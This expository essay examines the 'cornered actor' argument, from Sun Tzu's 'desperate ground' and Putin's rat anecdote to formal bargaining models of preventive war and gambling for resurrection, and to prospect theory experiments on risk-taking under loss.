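# The "cornered actor" argument: whether states and leaders with no acceptable exit take extreme risks

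## What the argument claims

The cornered actor argument holds that a government or leader who sees no acceptable way out of a conflict becomes more willing to take extreme and unpredictable action, so a rival should leave an exit open. Commentators apply it to sieges, sanctions and nuclear crises, often to support concessions that would otherwise look like weakness. The idea is very old, and its oldest versions are in some ways more careful than the modern ones.

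### From Sun Tzŭ to the rat

Sun Tzŭ, the reputed author of the Chinese military classic *The Art of War*, sorted the ground an army may occupy into nine kinds. Lionel Giles, in his 1910 English translation, called the last "desperate ground"; others call it "death ground". An army on this ground can save itself from destruction only by fighting at once. Sun Tzŭ advised it to fight, and the commentator Chia Lin explained that an army that fights with all its might has a chance of life, while one that clings to its corner will certainly die. Sun Tzŭ also advised the opposing commander to leave a surrounded army an outlet and not to press a desperate enemy too hard.

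People who repeat the rule today tend to leave out that the outlet is bait, and that Sun Tzŭ also told generals to corner their own men. Tu Mu, another of the commentators whom Giles translated, explained that the outlet is meant to make the enemy believe in a road to safety, so that he does not fight with the courage of despair. "After that, you may crush him," Tu Mu added. Sun Tzŭ advised generals to corner their own men because soldiers with no escape will prefer death to flight. The commentary gives an example from 532 AD, when a much larger army surrounded the general Kao Huan but left gaps in its lines. Kao Huan plugged the gaps with oxen and donkeys roped together, and his men, seeing that they had to conquer or die, charged and broke the enemy's ranks.

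A later maxim tells the victor to build his enemy a "golden bridge" to retreat across. Popular quotation pages such as Past Wisdom's *Build your opponent a golden bridge to retreat across* reasonably trace the idea to Sun Tzŭ, though his advice on surrounded armies mentions an outlet and no bridge. In Europe, Vegetius included a chapter whose English title is "The Flight of an Enemy should not be Prevented, but Facilitated" in *The Military Institutions of the Romans*, a treatise of about 390 AD. It is uncertain who first described the bridge as golden.

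The best-known modern statement of the argument is a story about a rat in *First Person* (Putin, Gevorkyan and colleagues, 2000), a book of interviews with Vladimir Putin from the year he became Russia's president. Putin recalled chasing rats with sticks in the stairwell of his childhood apartment building in Leningrad. Once he drove a huge one into a corner. With nowhere to run, it threw itself at him, then chased him across the landing and down the stairs until he slammed a door in its face. He called this a lesson "in the meaning of the word cornered" and drew no other moral from it in the passage.

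Other writers have drawn further lessons from Putin's rat story. Weiss (2014), in *Is Putin Really Cornered?*, used it to explain Putin's own conduct in Ukraine, reasoning that cornered prey is unpredictable. GZERO Media's *Putin, Ukraine, and the Rat Story* said he learned never to put anyone's back against the wall. According to a summary of Foreign Policy's *Vladimir Putin Often Backs Down* (2022), he concluded that one must fight every fight to the finish and assume no retreat, but neither rule appears in the rat passage. Claudia Rosett reread the passage for The New York Sun's *Ratman Rises?* and noted that Putin is the boy in the story and that the boy ran away, which most retellings miss. If the anecdote shows anything about him, it could as easily be that a pursuer gives way when his victim turns on him. A single memory of one rat is weak evidence for either reading.

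The image still appears in political commentary. In July, The Nation (2026) took issue with the Guardian columnist Simon Tisdall for calling Putin desperate, losing, and therefore at his most dangerous. Five months earlier, the retired American admiral James Stavridis had used the older phrase when he suggested that Iran's leaders might feel they stood on death ground, as Ma reported in *Iran is now on ‘death ground’ amid existential threat from U.S. attacks* (2026).

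### Four claims in one

In one short article, Weiss moved from Putin's unpredictability to his probable fear of regime change, and then to the need for talks and a compromise. Such shifts are typical of the argument. The image of a cornered actor covers at least four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: that cornered actors accept more risk, that they become harder to predict, that their opponents should leave them an exit, and that outsiders should believe a party that calls itself cornered.

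The claim about risk concerns actors' choices, so testing it requires comparing what cornered and uncornered actors chose when they faced similar odds.

Extreme behaviour can still be predictable, and being cornered can even make an actor easier to predict. Sun Tzŭ believed that surrounded soldiers reliably put up stubborn resistance, and he built tactics on that expectation. Showing that cornered actors are harder to predict would require forecasts made before the event and a higher error rate for the cornered cases. Even then, the uncertainty might be a deliberate strategy rather than a result of desperation. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), for example, contrasts a Russian strategy of manipulating uncertainty with an American strategy of reducing it.

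Whether to leave an opponent an exit depends on what must be conceded as well as on psychology. The political scientists Hale and Lenton urged the West to keep open Putin's option to back down or compromise, even if he was unlikely to use it. Keeping that option open may require conceding little. Other exits require large concessions, which may fall on a third party. Foreign Policy complained that fear of a cornered Putin lay behind Western pressure on Ukraine to give up territory. Someone who believes that cornered leaders gamble can still reject a particular exit because it concedes too much or would encourage the next aggressor to look desperate. Others may doubt that cornering changes anyone's appetite for risk but favour an exit simply because a settlement does less harm than a fight. The relevant evidence is what happened when coercing states offered exits and when they did not, and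 whether the targets trusted the offers. Targets have good reason for distrust, because an exit can be a trap, as in Tu Mu's baited outlet.

As Kao Huan's oxen show, an actor gains strength from having no way back, and it can gain much the same strength by persuading others that it has none. A government that wants concessions therefore has a motive to call itself cornered whether or not it is. Foreign Policy made this charge against Putin, arguing that he constructed the myth that he never retreats and that he often backs down when he meets resolve. Public warnings can't settle whether a leader is cornered, but comparing them with what the leader told advisers at the time would help.

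### Who counts as cornered

From here on, "cornered actor" means a state or leader who believes that every available option, including compliance and doing nothing, will end in a loss it cannot accept. The one partial exception is a long shot, which appeals to the actor because it might avoid such a loss, though it probably won't. An exit is an outcome short of victory that the actor could accept and believes it would actually get.

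Both definitions depend on what a government believes about its situation. It may distrust a good exit or fail to realize that it is doomed. Compliance matters as much as the other options, because a target that can end its trouble by giving in is under pressure but not cornered. Compliance often fails as an exit because the target lacks assurance, which is the coercer's promise not to punish it anyway if it complies. Weiss described such a case in 2014, when he argued that Western sanctions might reasonably lead Putin to think that the real goal was regime change in Russia and that retreating would be too dangerous.

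It also matters who faces the loss. A state can lose its independence or territory. A regime, meaning the ruling group and its institutions, can fall while the state survives. A leader can lose office, liberty or life while the regime continues under someone else. One of these losses can occur without the others more often than talk of "existential" threats suggests. Egypt suffered a humiliating defeat by Israel in 1967, yet its ruler, Gamal Abdel Nasser, stayed in power until he died. Foreign Affairs' *Why Putin May Endure* (2022) lists him among numerous autocrats who kept power after catastrophic military losses. A leader may also have an exit that the people around him lack. The commentary on Sun Tzŭ tells of the rebel Huan Hsuan, who in 404 AD kept a light boat tied to his warship so that he could escape if the battle went badly. His men lost the will to fight when they saw the boat,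 and the smaller loyalist force routed them. An exit for the country, in turn, may leave its leader facing a trial.

Weakness, anger and losing can each resemble being cornered, but they are different conditions. Weak states live for decades beside strong ones without anyone forcing a choice on them. An angry leader may have several decent options and refuse them all out of spite. Losing is the condition most often confused with being cornered, as in Tisdall's phrase about Putin. A government that is losing a war abroad can usually withdraw. The result may be humiliating and expensive, but the military situation alone doesn't determine whether it is unacceptable, or to whom.

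### A small lottery

A gamble's expected value is its average result over many plays, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose a government has holdings worth 100 to it, and a rival issues an ultimatum. If the government settles, it keeps 50 for certain. If it fights, it has a 40 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. Fighting then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, which is less than the certain 50. A government that fights on these terms shows risk acceptance, which means choosing a gamble over a certain outcome worth at least as much as the gamble's expected value.

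If the rival hardens its terms so that a settlement leaves the government only 10, the gamble is still worth 40 and now beats settling by a wide margin. A government with no taste for risk will fight, and so will a fairly cautious one. In both cases, an outside observer sees a weaker state start a war that it will probably lose, but only the first government has shown any risk acceptance. The second fights because the gamble is worth more than the settlement, which is the same calculation Chia Lin made for the army on desperate ground.

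The claim that cornered actors "take more risks" has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that they choose dangerous options because no safe ones remain, which is nearly true by definition and requires little psychology. The strong reading is that being cornered increases their appetite for risk, so they take gambles that are worse on average than a certain outcome they could have instead. This is a substantive psychological claim, like the one that prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, makes about people who see themselves as facing losses.

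Which reading is right affects how much the rival must offer. If the weak reading is a complete explanation, any trustworthy offer worth somewhat more than 40 should prevent the war, but if the strong reading is right, even 50 may fail. Trust also affects the calculation. Suppose the rival offers 50, but the government sees only an even chance that the rival will keep its word, and expects to lose everything if it doesn't. Settling is then worth 25 on average, so the government fights, even though the offer is generous and the government does not like risk. The result also depends on who is deciding, since a settlement worth 50 to the country may be worth nothing to a ruler whom it sends to prison.

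### What a fair test requires

Most of the popular evidence for the argument consists of striking gambles by actors in trouble. Such a list can't show much by itself, because it leaves out the actors who didn't gamble. In an invented example, a hundred governments are in conflicts, of which eighty are cornered and twenty are not. Eight of the cornered governments and two of the others take great gambles. Cornered governments account for eight of the ten gambles, but 10 per cent of each group gambled, so cornering made no difference.

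A fair test therefore has to include uncornered actors, some of whom take enormous risks. *Don't Panic About Putin* (2022) lists the American landing at Inchon in the Korean War as a gamble by a losing side. After weeks of North Korean advances, General Douglas MacArthur attacked a fortified site behind enemy lines and won. But the United States was hardly cornered, since it and its government would have survived defeat in Korea.

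The test also has to count cornered actors who did nothing or gave in, though there are fewer stories about them. The commentary on Sun Tzŭ dwells on trapped armies that broke out in a sandstorm or won with their backs to a river, but it also describes at least one trapped man who gave in. The general Ma Yuan was sent to destroy Wu-tu Ch'iang, a robber captain who had taken refuge in the hills. Ma Yuan didn't try to force a battle. He seized the positions that controlled the water and forage and waited until Ch'iang ran out of provisions and surrendered completely.

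To judge whether an actor was cornered, a researcher has to look at what it believed before it chose, rather than infer the answer from the choice. If a researcher takes Ch'iang's surrender as proof that he found surrender acceptable and so was not cornered, the argument becomes impossible to refute, because every actor who yields drops out of the count and only the fighters remain. Inferring from an attack that the attacker must have felt trapped is the same mistake in reverse. Minutes, private letters and orders from the time are better evidence of what an actor believed than memoirs, because a leader who gambled and lost has a strong motive to remember having had no alternative.

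Those same records should show what the actor expected the gamble to achieve. *Don't Panic About Putin* points out that gambles by losing sides usually rest on a theory of victory, an account of how the move could win. In the terms of the lottery, someone in the government thought the 40 per cent chance was real. A cornered government that can think of no such plan may do nothing, so a researcher explaining a gamble needs to know what plans were available as well as how bad the alternatives looked.

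## Formal models of why a cornered leader might gamble

A government that expects to get 40 out of a war will fight if its rival offers it only 10. But the rival would also lose something by fighting, so it should do better by offering a little more than 40 and keeping the rest. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) builds a theory around this puzzle. Fearon thought many writers had explained why war might look attractive to a rational leader, but not why two governments that both know war is wasteful fail to find a settlement they both prefer. Cornered actors see no settlement they could accept, so a theory of their behavior has to explain why a rational rival hasn't offered one.

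### Why a bargain should exist

In Fearon's illustration, two people bargain over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. A weaker person gets less from a settlement but still does better by settling than by fighting. If he has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, a fight is worth $10 to him and $50 to his opponent, so both gain from any split that gives him between $10 and $50. The range of such splits is $40 wide in both cases, because its width equals the combined cost of fighting.

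The result depends on three assumptions, which are that there is a true probability of victory, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The strong reading of the cornered actor argument contradicts the third. Fearon likened a leader with a general taste for risk to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets whose expected outcome is the loss of his state and regime. He doubted that many leaders had been like that, though he thought Hitler might have been.

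*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that even two compulsive gamblers would do better to toss a coin for the $100 than to fight over it. The toss gives each the same even chance as the fight and saves each of them $20. A lottery could also settle a dispute over something indivisible, such as a throne or a holy city. The argument is more about logic than diplomacy, since governments don't divide territory this way, though Fearon mentions Mafia families that apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery. The loser of the toss can still start a war, so the lottery helps only if both sides can commit to accepting the result. An appetite for risk therefore can't fully explain a war between states that agree on the odds, because something must also prevent them from making binding commitments.

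Fearon's account leaves two main explanations for war. One side may know things about its strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and have reason to lie about them. Or the sides may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Powell thought scholars had relied too heavily on hidden information, and cited Britain in 1939. Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If the war had come from a misunderstanding, better knowledge of his aims should have brought a deal closer. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

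### A state that expects to grow weaker

The commitment problem that best fits the cornered actor concerns a state in decline. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year but only q from next year on. The winner of a war takes the whole prize every year afterwards. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c a year, and the state values next year's benefits at a fraction d of this year's. An income of 1 a year forever is then worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), so an immediate war is worth (p − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state.

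If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can concede this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will have no reason to concede more than the declining state could then get by fighting, which is q − c a year. The declining state therefore attacks if

(p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(q − c)/(1 − d).

This is Fearon's condition, except that he treated the cost of war as a lump sum. Powell later showed that it is one of a wider class of cases in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace would save.

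With p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, war now is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the state's chances are about to fall to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.9, so the state attacks. If they will fall only to 0.55, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 0.45/0.1 = 5.05, so a rival can prevent the attack by conceding enough.

The attack leaves both sides worse off than a permanent division that gave the declining state 0.55 a year and its rival 0.45. But both know that from next year the rival will be able to take 0.9. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept one, but both know it would be worthless.

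The state in this example attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Fearon stresses that the attacker need not fear a later invasion. It also has no taste for risk, judges its chances correctly and does not misread its rival's motives. The example is a complete model of the weak reading of the cornered actor argument.

It is less clear that the attacker is cornered, because it is the stronger side, with a 60 per cent chance of victory. With these numbers it attacks as soon as q drops below about 0.544, even though peace would still leave it about 44 per cent of the prize every year. A state that has already fallen behind has no such motive. If p and q are both 0.2, war is worth 1 and peace up to 1.9. So the model explains attacks by states about to lose their position, including some very comfortable ones, but gives no reason to expect an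 attack from a state that has already lost it.

The exact threshold depends on who gets the part of the prize that peace saves from destruction. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers after the shift, so it keeps that part. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, war is worth 5.4 to the state. Peace is worth at most 3.52 if its chances fall to 0.2, and 6.36 if they fall to 0.55. The state still attacks in the first case and not in the second, but it now tolerates a larger fall, attacking only if its chances would drop below about 0.43.

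The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If, in Fearon's version, the declining state's chances fall from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years, by 0.05 a year, the rising state can now keep the peace. It has to hand over 95 per cent of the prize in the first year, 90 per cent in the second, and so on down to 60 per cent in the eighth, after which 10 per cent is enough. These concessions are enormous, but they still leave the rising state better off than a war would. The calculation is the same whether q is lowered by faster economic growth, a rearmament programme or a new technology such as artificial intelligence.

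Raising the cost of war, c, has a limited effect on the decision to attack because it lowers both the value of attacking now and what the declining state could extract later by threatening to fight. When the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.2, c would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.5, half the prize in every year, before attacking stopped being worthwhile.

Fearon suggests that the rising state could address the problem more directly by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Without such a remedy, the problem can be very hard to solve. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and how Russia would use it in the Balkans. Russia might well have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have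 enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He does not claim that it caused the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

Conceding to a demand can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, narrows this argument considerably. If each concession changes the military odds only slightly, the stronger state can take one slice after another and the target never fights, because fighting is never better than giving way. War requires a sudden jump in the odds, such as losing a mountain pass might cause. In Powell's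 amended version, the jump has to be large. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, only a jump of at least 11 percentage points guarantees a fight.

Powell adds a route to war that requires no decline. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the expense unbearable. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. He feared that it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower led the strongest country in the world, yet he described its position in terms close to the definition of a cornered actor, with even the status quo ending in a loss it could not accept. The United States did not start that war, which suggests that his alternatives were less stark than the letter implied.

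### A leader who expects to lose office

Fearon's inequality treats the state as a single person, but a leader's interests can differ from the country's. One result is what political scientists call "gambling for resurrection," in which a leader chooses a policy that is bad for the country on average because only an unlikely success would save him.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed a leader's gambling as a principal-agent problem, in which voters rely on a leader who knows more than they do about how a foreign intervention is likely to go. Voters also cannot tell an adventurous leader from a timid one, and the way they protect themselves gives some leaders a reason to take risks. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, removed the hidden information and still found leaders who gamble. If they are right, better-informed voters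 would not always prevent such gambles.

For example, suppose a leader loses office unless the result of a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, reaches 50. A settlement would yield 40 for certain. A risky offensive would yield 90 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so it averages 18, less than half of what the settlement offers the country. But the leader would certainly lose office under the settlement, while the offensive gives him one chance in five of keeping it. If he cares only about office, he attacks even without overrating his prospects, and he would do the same with one chance in a hundred. Fey and Ramsay reach a related conclusion about states, finding that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about winning.

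Goemans and Fey replace the sharp threshold with a curve. In their model, a leader needs the backing of more than half of a group of supporters, and each supporter becomes more likely to back him as the war's result improves. If the group is large, his chance of staying in office barely changes while results are very bad, rises steeply around the point where half the group backs him, and then levels off. Below that point he seeks risk because he has more to gain from a good surprise than to lose from a bad one, but above it he avoids risk because he could lose office and has little to gain. His attitude to risk can therefore change with the war's results, without any change in temperament.

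This makes evidence for the strong reading harder to find. A leader who prefers a gamble worth 18 to a settlement worth 40 may have developed a taste for risk out of desperation, or he may only be maximizing his chance of staying in office. Prospect theory predicts risk-seeking among people who face losses, so his choice fits both explanations. To separate them, a researcher would need either a setting in which nobody's job is at stake or good evidence of what the leader expected to happen to him.

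An offer of personal safety can lead a leader to settle instead of gambling. Suppose keeping office is worth 1 to him and disgrace after a failed gamble is worth 0, so an offensive with a 20 percent chance of success is worth 0.2. If he can settle and then retire unharmed, and he values that retirement at 0.5, he settles. He has to trust the offer, just as a state does, and the promise must also lapse if he gambles. If he could enjoy the same retirement after a failed offensive, the promise would only make the gamble safer for him. The offensive would then be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 he would get from settling.

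His own supporters would also struggle to make such a promise credible. Goemans and Fey point out that supporters would benefit from committing to spare a leader who starts from a bad position, because he would then have no reason to gamble with their country. But nothing stops them from removing him after a bad result. Powell describes a similar problem between domestic factions. A ruling faction may go to war if winning would improve its hold on power, even though the war destroys wealth that both factions could have shared. In his model, the ruling faction is more tempted to do this when the faction out of power gets a smaller share, so a country that treats ousted rulers harshly gives its present rulers more reason to gamble.

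Goemans and Fey find that a rational rival will sometimes refuse to concede enough to keep a threatened leader in office, even when he foresees that the leader will gamble. Suppose the rival has the upper hand and keeps office if his country gets half of whatever is in dispute. If the threatened leader needs 40 per cent to stay in office, a division exists that saves both, and they settle. If he needs two-thirds, no division saves both, and the rival would rather face the gamble than concede that much. Goemans and Fey argue that British leaders made this choice in the winter of 1916–17, when Germany was weighing unrestricted submarine warfare.

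### Different corners, different exits

An exit that would satisfy a declining state may not help a threatened leader. The state needs some reason to believe the peace will hold in later years, such as limits on its rival's forces, a slower shift in power, or a third party strong enough to enforce the terms. A comfortable exile for its president changes neither p nor q, so his successor would face the same calculation.

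Guarantees about the balance of power in ten years do not help the threatened leader. Raising his country's settlement from 40 to 49 makes no difference to him, but raising it to 51 matters a great deal. Safe retirement may persuade him to settle. The war may also end if someone replaces him, because a new leader whom nobody blames for the war can accept 40 and survive. An enemy who demands that the leader stand trial makes the gamble more attractive to him but does not change the declining state's calculation.

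In real crises, leaders probably fear both their country's decline and their own fall. A ruler who depends on his army may fear the country's decline mainly because it would turn the army against him. An outsider who offers only one kind of exit may then address the wrong fear. Researchers can judge which fear mattered more by checking whether leaders talked in private about the military balance in five years or about their own fate.

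### Risky choices and random ones

In both models, the cornered actor's choice is predictable. With q at 0.2, the declining state always attacks, and the leader who needs 50 always orders the offensive. But the results of these actions vary widely, so they are hard to forecast. Goemans and Fey treat the decision to end a war as a choice of variance, which is zero if the leaders settle and high if they fight on. A leader can raise the variance by stripping one part of the front of soldiers to break through at another, or by trying something new, such as an untested weapon.

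In one standard game, an actor with no way back is more predictable than one that can still retreat. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) describes a crisis in which each of two states either escalates or holds back. If one escalates alone, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. When both are free to choose, he thinks the most reasonable prediction is that each escalates at random one time in five, so both escalate in 4 per cent of cases. If one state destroys its own means of retreat before the other moves, it is certain to escalate. The other state knows this and backs down, so the first state wins.

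Outsiders may still mispredict cornered actors, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's state of mind. One reason is that they have to guess at the numbers. In the example of the declining state, an analyst who puts q at 0.55 will forecast peace and one who puts it at 0.54 will forecast war. Another is that actors hide their plans. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance against Russia, provided it attacked at once. Russia's leaders believed Japan would not dare. Fearon points out that Japan could not correct them without revealing how it meant to fight, which would have lowered its chances. The attack surprised Russia, but the Japanese council that decided on it had weighed the odds. Neither difficulty is unique to cornered actors, so the models do not support the claim that being cornered makes an actor less predictable.

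### Feigned desperation

In the crisis game, a government may have reason to call itself cornered when it is not. The economist Thomas Schelling, to whom Powell traces the bargaining approach to war, stressed that a negotiator with no choice has an advantage, because the other side must then decide whether disaster happens. Slantchev gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a military confrontation over Berlin. If they believed him, it no longer mattered how much Berlin was worth to either side.

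Opponents who really are desperate can be harmed because others have an incentive to pretend that they are. Suppose that a strong state is dividing 100 with a weaker one. A desperate opponent will fight for anything less than 50, an ordinary one will accept 30, and a war would leave the strong state with 40. If the strong state concedes 50, it keeps 50. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 against an ordinary opponent and ends up with 40 against a desperate one. Conceding is better only if the chance that the opponent is desperate is above two-thirds. An ordinary opponent who passes for desperate gains 20, so both kinds will claim to be desperate, and the strong state learns nothing from the claim. If it thinks the chance of desperation is below two-thirds, it offers 30, and the opponents who were telling the truth go to war. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, hidden information combined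 with a reason to misrepresent it.

Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, model a related problem. In their model, peace is the only outcome if it is common knowledge that both leaders are rational. But if a leader suspects that the other might be a "crazy type", who behaves aggressively whatever the consequences, even a rational leader may imitate that type, and war becomes possible. Acharya and Grillo work out when this imitation is to the leader's advantage. A rational leader has a similar incentive to imitate a desperate one, although a desperate leader, unlike a crazy type, stops fighting once the offer is good enough.

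To convince a sceptical opponent, a leader has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do. Slantchev advises giving up the option of retreating in a way that the opponent can observe and nobody can undo. A speech about having no choice meets neither condition. Even a real sacrifice proves only that the actor is trapped now, because it may have trapped itself to get better terms. Whether it did so matters little to the rival but matters to a researcher, because an actor that trapped itself took its great risk while it still had a way out, so its behaviour is not evidence that being cornered makes actors gamble.

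A more informative test is which exit the actor wants. A leader who really fears for his life will value a safe retirement highly, while one who only wants more territory and is using the fear as an argument will value it very little. Similarly, a state worried about the future balance of power should care more about limits on its rival's forces than about a payment today. Accepting an exit that addresses the stated fear is therefore good evidence that the fear was real. Refusing one is weaker evidence that it was not, since a cornered leader may turn down a good offer because he doesn't trust it.

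An actual gamble doesn't settle whether a leader is cornered either. Fearon notes that a small nation may fight a losing war against a large one to earn a reputation for being hard to subdue, and he names the Finns and the Chechens as possible examples. Goemans and Fey accept that a leader might choose a reckless gamble to signal resolve. A calm public manner also doesn't show that a government feels secure, because a cornered government may have reason to hide its position. If a declining state announces that it intends to attack before its rival overtakes it, the rival gains time to prepare or a reason to strike first.

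## Experiments on risk-taking under loss

In the models of the last section, people with no taste for risk take gambles that look desperate. The strong reading of the cornered actor argument also requires that trouble itself makes people keener to gamble. Experimenters can test this more directly than historians, because they can offer people a choice between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one, with stated odds, and count how many gamble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did this in the 1970s and built prospect theory on the answers. Writers who cite psychology to show that cornered leaders are dangerous usually have this theory in mind, though it predicts caution in some losing positions and gambling in others.

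### How prospect theory works

Older economic theory assumes that a person judges a gamble by how much he would own afterwards. In prospect theory, he judges it by how much he would gain or lose relative to a reference point. The reference point is often what he has now, but it may be what he had last year or what he hoped to have.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. A gain of x dollars has a value of

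x^0.88

and a loss of x dollars has a value of

−2.25 × x^0.88.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, so losing a second $50 hurts less than losing the first. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a bit more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

People also distort probabilities. In a gamble with one possible loss, the theory replaces the probability p of that loss with a weight,

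w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

For gains, the parameter is 0.61 instead of 0.69. A 5 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.11, an even chance gets 0.45 and a 95 per cent chance gets 0.85, so people overreact to small chances and underreact to large ones. The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. All these parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, so their second decimal place deserves little trust.

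Suppose someone must choose between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 50 in both cases. The certain loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4, and the gamble has a value of −0.454 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = −58.8. The gamble is less bad, so he takes it.

If the choice is between a certain loss of 5 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, the averages are again equal, but now the certain loss is worth −9.3 and the gamble −14.4. He accepts the small loss, much as people buy insurance, because he gives the small chance exaggerated weight. If he used the true probability of 0.05, the gamble would be worth only −6.5 and he would take it. With these parameters, he switches from caution to gambling when the chance of the large loss is just under one in four.

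The second choice resembles many crises between nuclear powers, where a government can accept a modest humiliation or run a small risk of catastrophe. Prospect theory predicts that it will usually accept the humiliation. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, point out that applications to foreign policy typically leave out probability weighting, and an analyst who does so will wrongly predict that the government takes the risk. By contrast, the theory predicts that a leader whose only hope is a gamble that will probably fail will take it if the certain alternative is nearly as bad as failure.

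The prediction of caution is less reliable when the chance of catastrophe is very small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them, and their formula fits best for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. A leader who thinks a step carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war might therefore treat that risk as a grave danger or ignore it.

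Loss aversion, probably the best-known part of the theory, has no effect on either of these choices, because its multiplier of 2.25 applies equally to both options. It matters in gambles that mix gains with losses, where it usually makes people more cautious. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study would accept a coin flip that could lose them $100 only if it could also win them about $202.

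A change in reference point can reverse that caution. A government content with what it has values an even chance of winning or losing 100 at about −35 and declines the bet. Another government has just lost 100 and still measures gains and losses from what it had before. For this government, the same bet means either getting back to zero or ending up 200 down, which it values at −108. Declining would leave it 100 down, which it values at −129, so it takes the bet. The two governments hold the same assets and face the same odds, and differ only in whether they have accepted the loss.

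### How much more an exit must offer

In the first section's lottery, a government with holdings worth 100 had a 40 per cent chance of keeping them all if it fought and a 60 per cent chance of losing them all. A risk-neutral government would accept any settlement above 40. A government that follows the 1992 formulas and treats outcomes as losses from its original 100 values a settlement of 50 at −70.4 and war at −67.1, so it fights. To prevent the war, the rival would have to leave it about 53.

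If the same government has already written off its holdings, it counts whatever it keeps as a gain. The formulas then predict that it will be cautious and settle for about 32. The change in reference point alone therefore shifts the settlement it will accept by about 20 points out of 100. A cornered government that has given up hope may be easier to settle with than a comfortable one that has recently suffered a setback.

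These calculations roughly estimate the size of the effect claimed by the strong reading. Psychology raises the minimum acceptable offer from 40 to 53. That increase would prevent a deal when the margin for agreement is narrow, but it makes no difference when the rival offers only 10, which is below both minimums.

The leader who wanted to stay in office needed a result of 50, and he turned down a settlement worth 40 for a 20 per cent chance of 90 and otherwise nothing. Prospect theory can explain why he would gamble, since he seems to face a loss, but not why he would take a bet this bad. The theory's 1992 formulas predict that he would settle, whether he measures the country's gains and losses from 50, 90 or 100. By gambling he gives up more than half of the settlement's value on average, and the students in the experiments gave up much less than that to take a risk. If a leader knows the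 odds and still takes such a bet, fear of losing office is the better explanation.

### The choice problems and their replications

For one problem in their original 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble loses 3,200 on average, 92 per cent took it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. The money was imaginary, but the amounts were large, since an Israeli family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. The study's participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and between 64 and 141 of them answered each problem.

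For their 1992 article, Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 students in three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed each student 56 gambles and had the student choose between each gamble and a range of certain amounts, to find the amount the student considered equal to the gamble. The median student treated an even chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $42. All 25 students mostly sought risk when the chance of a loss was 50 per cent or more, and mostly avoided it when a gain was equally likely. When the chance of a loss was 10 per cent or less, 80 per cent of their choices were cautious.

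The same data bear on the claim that cornered actors are harder to predict. The students were fairly erratic. When they valued the same gamble again in a later session, their answers correlated at only 0.55 with the earlier ones. But they were no more erratic about losses than about gains. Their valuations of one probable loss correlated at 0.44 with their valuations of another, against 0.39 for probable gains. The sample was only 25 students, none of them in any trouble, so the result can't settle the question, but it doesn't support the idea that facing a loss makes people's choices more random.

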